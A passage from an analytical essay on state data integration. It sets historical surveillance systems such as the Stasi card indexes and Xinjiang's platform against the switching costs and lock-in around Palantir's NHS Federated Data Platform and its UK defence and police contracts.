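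The Stasi kept much of its information on paper, and its central card indexes made the files usable. One index, F16, listed people's real names, dates of birth and a registration number. Clerks arranged the names by sound, so that an officer could find a Meyer whose name somebody had written as Maier. Splink handles the same matching problem with probabilities. A second index, F22, was arranged by registration number and gave the type of case and its code name.

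A Stasi officer needed both indexes to identify the informer behind a code name. Keeping the indexes separate resembles pseudonymisation, but it protected the Stasi's secrets from its own staff and did not protect the people in the files.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) measured how Stasi informers affected East German society. It compared places on either side of old administrative borders, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already troubled, which would make a simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched places misleading. Each Stasi district office recruited in its own way, so the number of informers could change sharply at a border while the people on both sides remained much alike.

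After reunification, people in places where the Stasi had used more informers trusted each other and institutions less. These places also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The method provides fairly convincing evidence that spying caused at least part of this.

It is less clear whether a data integration platform would have the same effect. East Germans had reason to suspect colleagues and friends of informing on them, whereas a platform analyses records without informants. A closer comparison is people avoiding institutions that keep records, such as the immigrants who stayed away from hospitals when ICE sought Medicaid data.

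All this information did not save the regime. The Stasi knew a great deal about popular discontent in 1989 but could not remove its causes. The leadership hesitated to use mass violence, the Soviet army stayed in its barracks, and citizens occupied Stasi offices within weeks of the Berlin Wall opening.

### A modern system in Xinjiang

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform comes closest to what critics of joined records fear. It collects information on people in Xinjiang, a region in the far west where about half the population are Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined a copy of the mobile app that officials use with the platform. The German security company Cure53 helped reverse-engineer the app, so the findings draw on its code as well as on official documents and interviews.

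Officials use the app to enter personal details, from a person's blood type to the colour of their car, and to report behaviour they consider suspicious. The app also sends them instructions to investigate people whom the central system has flagged. That system draws on checkpoints, cameras, phone data and records of electricity use. It can raise an alert when someone uses a phone registered to another person or uses an unusual amount of electricity. An official then visits the person, asks for an explanation, may search their phone for any of 51 forbidden network tools, and records the result in the app.

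Many of the triggers are legal and harmless. The app's categories include people who rarely use their front door, who don't socialise with neighbours, or who collect money for a mosque with "enthusiasm". Human Rights Watch found that the platform appeared to rely largely on simple rules that raise an alert when a condition is met. It could be oppressive without advanced AI because the state had already decided to treat ordinary religious and private life as a threat.

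According to a leaked official bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and placed 706 under criminal detention. They therefore detained about two-thirds of those flagged, and no court had to check whether the alerts were right.

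The platform also depended on people to enforce its decisions. The software identified people for officials to visit, but staff still had to make the visits, run the checkpoints and guard the camps. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs in Xinjiang in the year from August 2016.

A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, developed the app. The company supplied technical skill, but the state owned it, set its task and controlled the police who used the product. There is no sign that the company drove the policy or could have refused to carry it out. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence of what an unrestrained government can do with joined records, but much weaker evidence of how much leverage an independent supplier would have.

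### Two projects that Americans rejected

In 1965 a committee of social scientists under the economist Richard Ruggles proposed that the US government bring its statistical data together in a single centre. The plan became known as the National Data Center. Federal agencies held useful data on tapes and punch cards that researchers could not easily find or combine, and some of it was at risk of being lost. The plan's supporters wanted statistics, not files on individuals, but combining two agencies' data on the same person required keeping something that identified that person.

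Cornelius Gallagher, a Democratic congressman, held hearings in July 1966, and newspapers warned of a national file on every citizen. In 1968 a House committee recommended that work on the centre stop until its planners could guarantee privacy. The government never built the centre, and the debate helped lead to the Privacy Act of 1974.

Paul Baran, one of Gallagher's witnesses and an engineer at the research organisation RAND, saw why this victory might not last. Baran, whose work on networks later influenced the internet, warned that separate computer systems were already becoming connected. Together they could do what people feared a national centre would do, even if nobody ever approved one. In 1977 the welfare department began looking for fraud by using a computer to compare lists of welfare recipients with federal payroll records, which required no such centre.

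The second project was Total Information Awareness, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral whose convictions over the Iran–Contra affair an appeals court had overturned. It aimed to detect terrorist plots by searching for patterns in huge numbers of transactions, such as travel bookings, purchases and medical records. Its logo showed an eye above a pyramid, looking at the globe. Journalists, civil liberties groups and members of both parties attacked the programme. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but Congress ended its funding in September 2003.

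But the same law allowed work on some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence. Shane Harris reported in the National Journal in 2006 that major parts of the programme had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency under new names, including Basketball for the prototype system and Topsail for another component. Research on protecting privacy, which Poindexter had also funded, did not continue.

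Opponents could defeat both projects because each had a name, a budget and a stated aim of bringing data together. Campaigners can oppose the British contracts for the FDP or Nectar separately, but no minister has proposed a national system that joins them, so Parliament has no such plan to vote down. Any later links might resemble the welfare comparison of 1977, with each one small and defensible by itself.

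### Where the comparison fails

Nobody in the occupied Netherlands could vote out the Germans or sue to get a name removed from a list, and people in Xinjiang today largely lack such remedies too. Britain and the United States have checks on state surveillance. A judge limited what ICE could receive, police forces have left Nectar, and journalists have published contracts and user guides that officials had not released. Anyone who predicts that Palantir's platforms will lead to something like Xinjiang has to explain how all of these checks would fail.

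The internment of Japanese Americans is the most useful warning because it happened in a democracy. The United States had elections, independent courts and a free press in 1942, and the director of the FBI thought the case for mass removal had not been made. The country did not repudiate the policy until the 1980s, four decades after it had locked people up. Elections gave little protection to those the policy harmed most, since the law barred first-generation Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens and so from voting, and many of the people in ELITE cannot vote either.

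The analogy with present contracts is even weaker for the vendor. The Dutch inspectorate, the Census Bureau and the Stasi were all part of the state, China's contractor was state-owned, and Germany could take control of Dehomag when it wanted to. In each case the government held the power, and no government had to bargain with an independent company that also supplied its hospitals and army. These cases therefore cannot show whether such a company could use one ministry's dependence to gain influence over another.

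## How one supplier becomes hard to replace

The NHS rents its data platform from a company it cannot command, so it has to negotiate. The terms it can get depend partly on how much it would cost to leave.

### The price of leaving

A switching cost is everything a customer must spend or lose to change supplier. For the NHS, that might include running a tender, connecting new software to old hospital systems, retraining staff and paying for two platforms during the changeover. The economist Paul Klemperer showed in the 1980s that such costs give a supplier power over its existing customers even when a rival sells an equally good product. A customer will accept a higher price as long as the extra is less than the cost of switching.

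The incumbent, meaning the supplier already in place, can therefore charge more than a rival, up to the yearly value of the switching cost. Let S be the switching cost, n the number of years for which the customer still needs the service, and r the discount rate, which makes later payments count for less. The largest yearly premium is then:

S × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Suppose a hypothetical customer needs a platform for four more years and would have to spend £60m to switch. At a discount rate of 3.5%, which the Treasury uses for most public projects, the incumbent could charge a premium of up to about £16.3m a year over a rival's price without making it worthwhile to switch. If the rival would charge £40m a year, the incumbent could charge £56m and keep the customer, but at £57m the customer would save money by leaving. With eight years to go, the £60m would be spread over a longer period,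 and the largest premium would fall to about £8.7m a year.

These are upper limits. If the contract fixes the price, the supplier cannot use its position until renewal, or until the customer wants something the contract does not cover. A rival may offer to pay part of the switching cost. A supplier that hopes to win other public contracts also has a reputation to protect.

A firm end date reduces the premium much further. If the customer is certain to switch in four years, staying only postpones the £60m bill. The delay is worth about £2.1m a year in interest, so the incumbent can add no more than that to its yearly price. But if the incumbent might win the next contract too, the customer might never pay the £60m, and the incumbent regains much of its advantage.

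In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the way a customer that once chose among many bidders can end up facing only one. After signing a contract, the customer and supplier both invest in things that are worth little outside the relationship. For example, hospital analysts learn to use Palantir's Foundry software, and Palantir's engineers learn the quirks of the hospital's 20-year-old patient system. When the contract comes up for renewal, no other bidder has either advantage.

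Palantir also depends on the NHS, because it would lose what it had invested there if the contract ended. But Palantir could survive losing the contract more easily than a hospital could manage without its theatre schedule. The FDP brought in about £25m a quarter over its first two years, which is between 1% and 2% of Palantir's recent worldwide revenue.

### Why the first contract can be almost free

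A supplier that expects to earn a premium later has good reason to accept a loss at the start. In the invented example, the four years of premiums are worth £60m today. If a free trial costs the supplier £5m and raises its chance of winning that business by ten percentage points, the trial adds £6m in expected premiums and leaves the supplier £1m ahead on average.

Switching costs usually weaken competition and help incumbents, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer concluded in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their 2007 survey of the research. Customers do not always lose, however, because suppliers may compete so hard for new business that the early discounts make up for the later prices. A buyer can best protect itself before it signs, when several suppliers still want the work and will accept strict exit terms to get it.

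A supplier may set a low first price to show that an unfamiliar product works or to help in an emergency, so the low price does not prove that the supplier plans to overcharge later.

### From a £1 trial to a £330m contract

Palantir's work for the NHS began during the covid emergency. Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Downing Street called in technology companies in February 2020 and asked what each could do to help. Palantir offered to bring the health service's data together for free. He said it charged £1 for what was in effect a three-month trial only because the NHS needed the company on its payment system. He compared this to a newspaper subscription that starts with a few free issues. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, replied that this approach can discriminate against smaller businesses, which cannot afford to give their services away.

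Mosley's account may well be true, since nobody knew in early 2020 how long the pandemic would last. But whatever the motive, the trial had the effect that Williamson's theory predicts. By the end, some Palantir engineers knew NHS data, and the NHS had staff who knew how to use the company's software.

Paid work followed, including a £23m deal for the Covid-19 data store. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, says it successfully challenged the data store deals (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

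The largest contract is for the FDP. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, any eligible company could bid, and several assessors scored the bids against set criteria. In November 2023 they chose a consortium led by Palantir that includes Accenture and PwC. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England official responsible for the platform, told the Health and Social Care Committee that the process had taken more than 15 months.

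Preet Kaur Gill, then the health minister in charge of the platform, said officials had looked for British companies able to do the work and found none. Shadbolt told the same hearing that nothing suggests Britain lacks the talent to build an equivalent, though he was less sure that British companies could do it as quickly. Coleman accused Palantir of "lowballing" to win, but gave no figures. Even an honest and open tender would have favoured a company that had already spent more than three years working with the data.

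The contract began in March 2024 and commits the NHS to three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more, up to March 2031. NHS England lists these short commitments among its protections against lock-in. Wrigley has heard that officials approved the spending only on condition that the NHS build its own replacement within the seven years, though he produced no document to support this.

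NHS England's first chance to leave the contract was in March 2027. Gill agreed with Coleman that the contract would end then unless the government extended it, although politicians call this a break clause. NHS England still had to give 90 days' notice if it was not going to extend, so it had to decide by December 2026.

Meanwhile, the platform spread. According to slides from the Strategy Unit (2025), an NHS analysis team, NHS England had recently begun letting trusts use the FDP as their main data platform, with national funding for seven years. A trust that pays nothing for the FDP has a reason to drop a system it pays for itself. If it does, it will have no system to go back to when the national funding ends.

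In its October 2025 planning guidance, NHS England asked all providers to use the platform. An MP complained in Parallel Parliament's *NHS Federated Data Platform Debate* (2026) that NHS England had also demanded in the guidance that they remove existing local systems for analysing data, which "results in further lock-in". Bhayat told the Health and Social Care Committee that NHS England had since clarified that trusts with better tools could keep them.

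By June 2026 the platform was live at 139 trusts, according to Gill. But Good Law Project says freedom of information replies later showed that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from the platform had not used it at all. Those trusts could leave at almost no cost, unlike a hospital that uses the platform every morning to plan its operations, so a single national figure for the switching cost would hide large differences.

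### The decision of November 2026

In early November the Financial Times reported on the government's review of the contract. According to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), the review concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive. On 16 November, Frith told MPs that the contract would continue to March 2029. Stan reports that he called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination". The tender for a new contract will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months.

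The argument for continuity is serious. Gill had told MPs in June that an exit would disrupt staff who use the platform to manage waiting lists, discharges and vaccinations. Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer for the health department and NHS England, said that leaving a supplier usually takes one to three years. Developers would have to stop improving the old platform so that the new one could catch up. The argument's strength depends on how much the platform helps patients, which nobody has yet measured properly.

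In Foxglove's reply, *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) points to a contract schedule that requires Palantir to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends. If the government had let the contract end in March 2027, this support could have lasted until March 2029, when ministers now plan to end the contract. A government answer published by UK Parliament had also said that the contract contains controls to protect patient services if it is terminated.

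This is a good answer to the claim that the NHS needed a replacement within four months, but the two routes are not equivalent. During a termination period the NHS would be winding the platform down, whereas under an extension it can keep adding hospitals and features. Without an extension, it would also have had to start a tender almost immediately. It would have had about 27 months from January 2027 to complete both the tender and the move, which is within Thompson's range but leaves little room for delay.

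The government was partly responsible for the four-month deadline. In June, Coleman had urged officials to decide by the summer. Bhayat replied that the review would report in early autumn, and he could not say whether a new supplier could be in place by March. Hennessy thought then that it was not yet too late, depending on what the NHS wanted to buy.

By Thompson's estimate, the NHS would have had to start work by March 2026 to leave cleanly in March 2027. If leaving took the full three years, the NHS would have had to start in the month the contract began. A three-year break point therefore protects a customer only if the customer prepares to use it well in advance.

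The same problem could return in 2029. An 18-month tender that starts in July 2027 will finish in January 2029, about two months before the contract ends. If it starts in October or later, it will finish after the contract ends. The NHS may then need Palantir's termination help. If it uses the full 24 months, it will still have Palantir's software in March 2031, the last date the original contract allowed.

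The Doctors' Association UK has signed a joint statement calling for an exit plan before the NHS picks a new supplier, and the science committee wanted a fully costed one by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Thompson told MPs that officials can work through the risks only once they know the winning bidder. That is true of the details of the new software, but the NHS can list every connection, application and dashboard that would have to be replaced before it knows who will win.

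Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid again. Hegarty quotes an email from Palantir's chief lobbyist telling MPs that the extension was a "certainty" and setting out how the company would use the time to position itself for future contracts. Any supplier would do the same, but it means 2029 is not yet the firm end date that would remove most of an incumbent's bargaining power.

The decision shows lock-in, at least for two years, because the cost of leaving was a stated reason to stay. It is weaker evidence that ministers would otherwise have left in 2027, because Gill had said she was happy with the platform and Thompson said it worked "incredibly well". The decision also does not show that Palantir obtained a higher price.

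### What the NHS could take with it

To support his denial of technical lock-in, Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Palantir stores the data in open formats and that customers write their code in common languages such as Python, so they can "lift and shift" both to another platform. When Onwurah asked what exactly a customer could take, Mosley said they would keep the data and the logic, meaning the code that transforms the data, but would need "some substitute for the connections".

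Shadbolt and Hennessy later gave the Health and Social Care Committee a fuller picture. Together with Mosley's evidence and NHS England's account of the contract, it suggests roughly this division:

| Part of the platform | If the NHS changes supplier |
|---|---|
| Data | The NHS can export them |
| Logic written in common languages | The NHS keeps it, and programmers adapt it |
| Canonical data model | The NHS keeps it and gives it to the next supplier |
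| Connections to hospital systems | The new supplier builds its own |
| Foundry's tools | They stay with Palantir |
| Workflows, such as booking an operating slot | Staff and the new supplier rebuild them |
| Staff skill | Knowledge of NHS data carries over, but experience with Foundry is much less useful |

The data model is the most valuable thing the NHS can keep. NHS England says it owns the model because it commissioned it, and that it also owns any products the NHS built, while Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. Karin Smyth, then a health minister, described the model in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025) as an open schema that everyone who connects to the platform must use, and said NHS England had taken steps to publish it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

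Shadbolt was more cautious. He said NHS experts supplied much of the medical knowledge, but Palantir's engineers would also have mapped it into the company's own format. He advised MPs to make sure the model was "clean", with a warranty from Palantir that it contained none of the company's intellectual property. He did not think an ontology was unique to Palantir, since the medical profession has its own agreed standards. Mosley said Palantir supports two of them, FHIR and OMOP.

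Owning the model means owning a set of definitions. If it defines an operating slot as a theatre, a surgeon and a start time, any new supplier can read that definition. But a manager also needs a screen for moving patients between slots, a check that the surgeon is free and a way to write the booking back into the hospital's own system. If these were built with Foundry's tools, a new supplier cannot recreate them from the definition alone.

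Hennessy compared the FDP to a bank vault in which each trust has a safety deposit box. Trusts can build things with the vault's tools and bring some of their own. A trust that moves to another bank takes the contents of its box but leaves the bank's tools behind, and it may never have fully understood how those tools worked. Hennessy agreed that the NHS would learn the full effect only when it tried to leave.

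How much work a trust would lose by leaving Foundry depends on how its staff built it. A technical post, longform.social's *The Canonical Data Model and the FDP*, recommends writing in SQL and PySpark, two widely used ways of processing data, because other platforms can run them. It says other platforms probably can't run the data pipelines and dashboards that people build in Foundry without writing code. A hospital with few programmers will rely most on those features. Hennessy agreed that organisations that had very little before the FDP are now most at risk of lock-in, and his survey found that they were also benefiting most.

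Palantir will also have learned things that aren't in any export file. Shadbolt said the supplier will have gained "valuable knowledge" of the NHS's workflows and of the questions staff most often ask of the data. He wanted the NHS to find a way to keep some of that value, since taxpayers had paid for it. Wrigley, who has read the contract, said it was the first he had seen to mention know-how, and that it leaves this entirely with Palantir. In the next tender, Palantir could use its experience to estimate the cost of connecting a difficult hospital, while its rivals would have to guess and allow for unexpected problems.

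NHS England hopes that other companies will reduce its dependence on Palantir by selling applications through a marketplace called the Solution Exchange. Shadbolt told MPs that newcomers do not yet have a real opportunity there to show that their products work better. Even a thriving marketplace would solve only part of the problem. A trust could replace a Palantir application with another company's, but if both run on Foundry, each new application adds to what the NHS must rebuild when it leaves Foundry. *Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears* (Yan and Sethi, 2026) compares this to the way an iPhone ties its owner to Apple's other products.

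The NHS's own staff could make it much easier to switch suppliers. NHS England says they already run and maintain the platform's core services and many of the national products. But Hennessy said that the NHS had lost data specialists to voluntary redundancy, and that it had become "overly reliant" on suppliers' skills because it had not developed its own workforce. Bhayat confirmed that the regional boards and NHS England would have fewer people. The NHS will need many of the same specialists to write the new tender, judge the bids and move the data.

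### Customers that left or never joined

Mosley's example of an easy exit was a Cabinet Office system that tracked goods crossing the border after Brexit. Palantir supported it from about 2020 until the contract expired in 2024. By then, he said, the problem was less urgent, and the Cabinet Office exported its data and logic to another system. "As far as I know, that went seamlessly," he said. Wrigley had heard that the system ended up unused and that Palantir resisted shutting it down.

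Neither man offered documents, so the dispute remains open. Even if Mosley is right, the case would be a weak test, because the Cabinet Office no longer needed the service urgently and could tolerate an interruption that a hospital with patients waiting for surgery could not.

The housing ministry provides better evidence. It had used Palantir's software to match Ukrainian refugees with British hosts under the Homes for Ukraine scheme, and Yan and Sethi report that it replaced the software with its own technology. Gill cited both the ministry and the scheme as proof that the government can leave Palantir, though they appear to be the same case. That case shows that a department can take over a working public service from the company. The FDP, however, serves many tasks, and its contract funds up to 240 organisations, each with its own old systems to reconnect.

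Greater Manchester's regional health board, which oversees services for 2.8 million people, avoided the problem by refusing to join. Yan and Sethi report that the board cited unresolved security risks and said its own technology was better. Its platform combines components from different suppliers, and Hennessy said an organisation with such a system can replace one part "without ruining the whole thing". Shadbolt called Manchester "proof of what you can do", although he noted that not all its components are British.

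Manchester still uses some Palantir software. Gill pointed out that the area's hospitals use the FDP even though the board does not, and Bhayat said that every NHS trust there uses one of its tools for managing diagnostic tests. Hennessy distinguished between the needs of a board, which plans services for a population, and those of a hospital, which has to schedule patients. His platform meets the board's needs, but that does not prove the NHS could quickly replace the software in operating theatres.

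A local system gives the NHS something to bargain with. Hennessy named Leeds, Dorset, Kent, London and the Thames Valley as other areas with good systems of their own. If these are still running when the tender opens in 2027, their suppliers can show buyers a working product, and Palantir will have to price its bid accordingly. If trusts and boards have switched them off by then to adopt the FDP, rebuilding them will add to the cost of leaving it.

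## Whether contracts in several ministries add up to leverage

Palantir would be hard to replace in the NHS and probably harder in the Ministry of Defence. But holding both contracts gives it more power than two unrelated suppliers would have only if the contracts affect each other. This could happen through a bottleneck, where replacing the company in both places at once costs more than two separate replacements would, or through linkage, where the company can credibly make its terms for one ministry depend on what another ministry does.

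Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving Palantir would cost the NHS £60m and the Ministry of Defence £90m. If both needed the same few hundred engineers in the same year, they would bid up each other's costs, and the total might be £170m instead of £150m. They could avoid the extra £20m by leaving at different times. However, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Transparency Notice* (2025), its agreement with Palantir runs until 31 March 2029. Ministers now plan to end the NHS contract in the same month. The overlap could save money if the two organised a single tender for the tools they both need.

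To use one contract as leverage over another, a vendor needs a believable threat. If Palantir hinted that NHS hospitals would get worse support unless the Ministry of Defence renewed its agreement, it would be risking its larger contract to save the smaller one. The FDP has brought in about £100m a year, while the defence agreement averages £80m. Palantir would also face claims for breach of contract and alarm its other customers. Health ministers would suffer the harm but defence ministers would decide on the renewal, so the threat would work only on someone who cared about both, such as the prime minister. There is no public evidence that Palantir has tried this.

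### A state that bargains one ministry at a time

Divided government therefore gives some protection against linkage, but it also stops the state from bargaining as one large customer. The Cabinet Office's list of strategic suppliers exists partly to solve that problem, and Palantir is not on it. Chris Ward, a Cabinet Office minister, said in March 2026 that this is why the Cabinet Office holds only limited information about the company. Later that month he told Parliament that officials choose strategic suppliers by the scale, scope and criticality of their services.

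A few weeks earlier, defence minister Luke Pollard called Palantir "a strategic supplier to the Ministry of Defence", according to Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). Both ministers could be right, since a company can be vital to one department without meeting a government-wide threshold. But hospital operations and military planning are hard to describe as narrow in scope or low in criticality. No Crown Representative is currently responsible for noticing that the two largest contracts end together, or for asking Palantir for a better price on one because of its business in the other.

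### What carries over from one contract to the next

Shared data models connect the ministries less than they might seem to. If a hospital abandoned the NHS's model, the army's software would work just as well. The underlying product and the people who know it carry over more easily between ministries. An analyst who learned Foundry in the NHS can use it at the Home Office, which makes the next purchase a little cheaper.

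Defence has a stronger connection, but it is with other countries. The Ministry of Defence listed the loss of interoperability with NATO and other allies among the disadvantages of changing supplier. If only Britain changed supplier, it would be harder to exchange data with allies that stayed, but they would all keep that ability if they moved to a common replacement. Leaving together would therefore be easier than leaving separately, whereas a bottleneck would make it harder. Each country still has a reason to wait for the others. Economists call this a network effect, and it can keep customers with a supplier that makes no threats. Police forces that share intelligence through Nectar could face the same problem. A hospital and a tank regiment have little to exchange, so neither has to stay with the supplier because the other does.

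A shortage of security-cleared staff is the most likely cause of a bottleneck across British departments. Engineers must pass vetting, which can take months, before working on classified networks, and few people have both the clearance and the skills to rebuild a data platform. According to Hansard, one peer feared a longer-lasting problem, in which the state would own its data but Palantir would hold the expertise in applying AI to it.

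A good reputation in one ministry also helps a vendor win business in others. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a former minister cited Palantir's work for the NHS and Ukrainian refugees while regretting that the mayor of London had kept it out of a police contract. The minister answering for the government defended the company's contracts with figures on extra patients treated. An official who picks a supplier that hospitals and the army already use will find the choice easier to defend if the project fails. But Palantir's reputation doesn't stop anyone from refusing it, and a poor evaluation of the NHS platform would damage its defence sales in the same way.

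A company needs less lobbying per contract as it wins more contracts, because one meeting can help with all of them. In February 2025 the prime minister visited Palantir's Washington office, where, according to Ward, he heard a short presentation, toured the premises and met staff. Berry (2026), a Green MP, wrote to the cabinet secretary asking him to investigate what influence Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador at the time, had on the company's contracts. Her letter gives no evidence of such influence. Palantir has since hired Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, as a senior vice-president. Large contractors commonly hire former politicians, which is more likely to get them a hearing than a favourable decision.

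### Bundles and awards without competition

In August 2025 the US Army merged 75 contracts for Palantir's software into one agreement. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026) puts the agreement's value at up to $10bn, which is a spending cap, not a commitment. Buying in bulk can bring discounts and a single set of terms. But with a bulk discount, how much one unit buys also affects what others pay.

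Suppose two army commands each want $50m of software at list price, with 10% off if they buy at least $80m between them. Together they pay $90m. If one command moves to a rival, the other loses the discount and pays $50m instead of $45m. The army as a whole then saves money only if the rival charges less than $40m, even though the command that moved had been paying $45m. Such an agreement would create linkage, but only a mild form that the buyer accepted in exchange for a lower price, and it would stay inside one department. No known agreement makes the price of Palantir's software in one British ministry depend on purchases by another.

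The British defence agreement, worth £240.6m over three years, shows how a supplier can win a contract without competing for it. The Ministry of Defence announced on 17 December 2025 that it would award the contract directly, and signed it on 30 December. It relied on two exemptions in the Procurement Act 2023, one for work that only one supplier can do for technical reasons and one for cases where changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. A new supplier would have to rebuild the underlying system and get it approved again at the required security levels, while the ministry would have to retrain staff and would face disruption to its operations and planning.

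These are good reasons not to switch quickly, but they are weaker evidence that nobody else could do the work. The ministry argued that only Palantir can license and fully support Palantir's architecture, which is true of most companies and their own software. A minister told the Lords that there was "no point going out to procurement when the only provider was Palantir". Onwurah (2026), in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, replied in effect that Palantir is one of several firms selling this kind of software. Both could be right, since several companies might have been able to build the system originally even if none could now take it over without rebuilding it.

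The justification is therefore evidence of lock-in within defence. It mentions allies but not the NHS or the police, so it is not evidence of leverage across British ministries. The minister also said the ministry was looking at smaller companies so that it could hold a competition next time.

ICE is an American example that does cross departments. In April 2026 it forecast a competitive five-year contract, worth $5m to $10m, to support its system for tracking visa checks. On 7 October it published a justification for cancelling the competition and moving the system onto Palantir's Foundry. Tang reports that Steampunk, the existing contractor, received $1.65m to keep the old system running for up to two years. ICE had already paid Palantir about $45.8m in June to modernise its investigative case management.

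The State Department and Customs and Border Protection also rely on these visa records. If either wanted a different supplier for its part of the screening, it would probably have to connect the new software to ICE's platform or persuade ICE to move as well. Tang argues that each system ICE moves onto the platform makes the next one cheaper to move and the platform harder to leave. That is plausible, but ICE published no price for the move, so outsiders can't tell whether taxpayers will get any of the saving.

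### What happened when London refused

When a public body refuses a vendor a contract, it is possible to check whether the vendor uses its other government contracts as leverage. In May 2026 the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) blocked a two-year, £50m contract for Palantir to automate intelligence analysis at the Metropolitan Police. According to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026), City Hall objected that the force had seriously considered only one supplier. Police Professional's *London mayor blocks proposed MPS contract with Palantir* (2026) reports that MOPAC also worried about the force depending too heavily on one company's technology. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, the force's deputy commissioner, Jukes (2026), replied publicly because he felt he could not leave the charge of a "clear and serious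 breach" unanswered.

Palantir sued, claiming the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had made a political decision. Before the refusal, Khan's spokesperson had said the mayor was concerned about firms that act "contrary to London's values". The two sides settled in October. Prinsley (2026), in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’*, reports that the case may have cost taxpayers up to £3.3m. MOPAC stood by its decision but said it was not based on the company's values or ethics, and that Palantir was welcome to compete for the work.

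Palantir is already back at the Met on a smaller scale. In June a minister told the Lords that the mayor and the police commissioner had agreed to a 12-month proof of concept. Jaffer (2026) reports in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* that in December Mosley told the London Assembly the force was running an AI pilot with Palantir on "integrity problems within the Met".

Nothing suggests that Palantir answered the refusal by treating the NHS or the army worse. It went to court, as any bidder can, but its other contracts may have made the lawsuit more worthwhile. Koopman (2026), in *Khan climbdown*, understands that the company sued partly to avoid discrimination in future contracts and to repair its reputation. A company with a single £50m deal at stake might hesitate to sue a customer, but one with nearly £1bn of British public contracts has more to lose if other buyers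 also decide that its values disqualify it. Public bodies that saw the settlement may now be more reluctant to cite a supplier's ethics, though they can still reject a bid for poor value or a flawed tender.

### The science committee's report

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further in June 2026, warning that Palantir's growing presence in the public sector was an "unacceptable point of weakness". In *Rewiring the state* (2026), they named lock-in as one of four barriers to better digital services and found the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers. They considered Palantir the most concerning example, ahead of Microsoft and Amazon (UK Parliament, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026).

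*UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract* reports that the committee denied its view was "ideologically motivated" or reflected doubts about the quality of Palantir's products. Yet the committee also found a "clear mismatch with UK values", as quoted in Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS* (2026). That objection would justify replacing Palantir with another large supplier, whereas an objection to dependence would apply to the new supplier too.

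The committee's recommendations, as Computer Weekly and UK Parliament set them out, went well beyond one company:

| Subject | What the committee asked the government to do |
|---|---|
| NHS platform | Use the 2027 break clause, replace Palantir with an in-house system or a UK-owned and UK-based supplier, and publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026 |
| Patient data | Explain what access Palantir has, its legal basis, who authorised it and when, and whether anyone consulted the information commissioner |
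| Single patient record | Give priority to UK-owned and UK-based suppliers, and award all contracts through open tenders |
| Defence | Explain why Palantir won the £240m contract without competition |
| Smaller firms | Make public bodies spend a minimum share of their technology budgets on British start-ups and small firms, with quarterly updates |
| Lock-in | Have the Government Digital Service (GDS) write a strategy to end it, with targets for using more suppliers and quarterly reports |
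| Cloud services | Publish each company's contracts, values, break clauses, licence terms and value for money; explain how the planned all-of-government contract will prevent lock-in and involve the competition authority |
| Sovereignty | Define technology sovereignty, review the definition every year and explain how the government will support sovereign alternatives |
| Open source | Change procurement law so that public bodies must put open source tools ahead of proprietary ones |
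| American access to data | Set out plans for protecting citizens' data if the United States uses the CLOUD Act, and share the impact assessments |
| European practice | Set up a unit to learn from the EU and its members, especially about sovereign alternatives |
| Leadership | Appoint a cabinet-level minister and a senior chief digital officer to run GDS, review its remit and publish a delivery plan |
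| Data security | Adopt a strategy to improve how public bodies protect data, and fix the weaknesses before introducing digital identity |
| Money and old systems | Publish what each department spends on digital projects, and coordinate the repair of outdated systems |

Onwurah, who chairs the committee, warned that dependence on a few suppliers weakens the government's position in price negotiations, discourages competitors and creates a single point of failure for attackers to target. The last is the best argument for looking at ministries together. Departments can normally avoid a bottleneck by leaving the supplier in different years, but a serious flaw in shared software, or the supplier's collapse, could force them all to act in the same week.

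According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government agreed in its October reply to write a strategy for ending lock-in and gave more detail on which engineers can access data through the FDP. It said its financial systems could not produce annual figures on digital spending. It neither accepted nor rejected the call to use the break clause, and in November it extended the contract.

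Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, had predicted something like this, telling Computer Weekly that select committees "shine a light; they don't drive change". He also thought the MPs had chosen the wrong main target. In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, he argued that the government depended more on Microsoft, whose software was on every civil servant's desktop.

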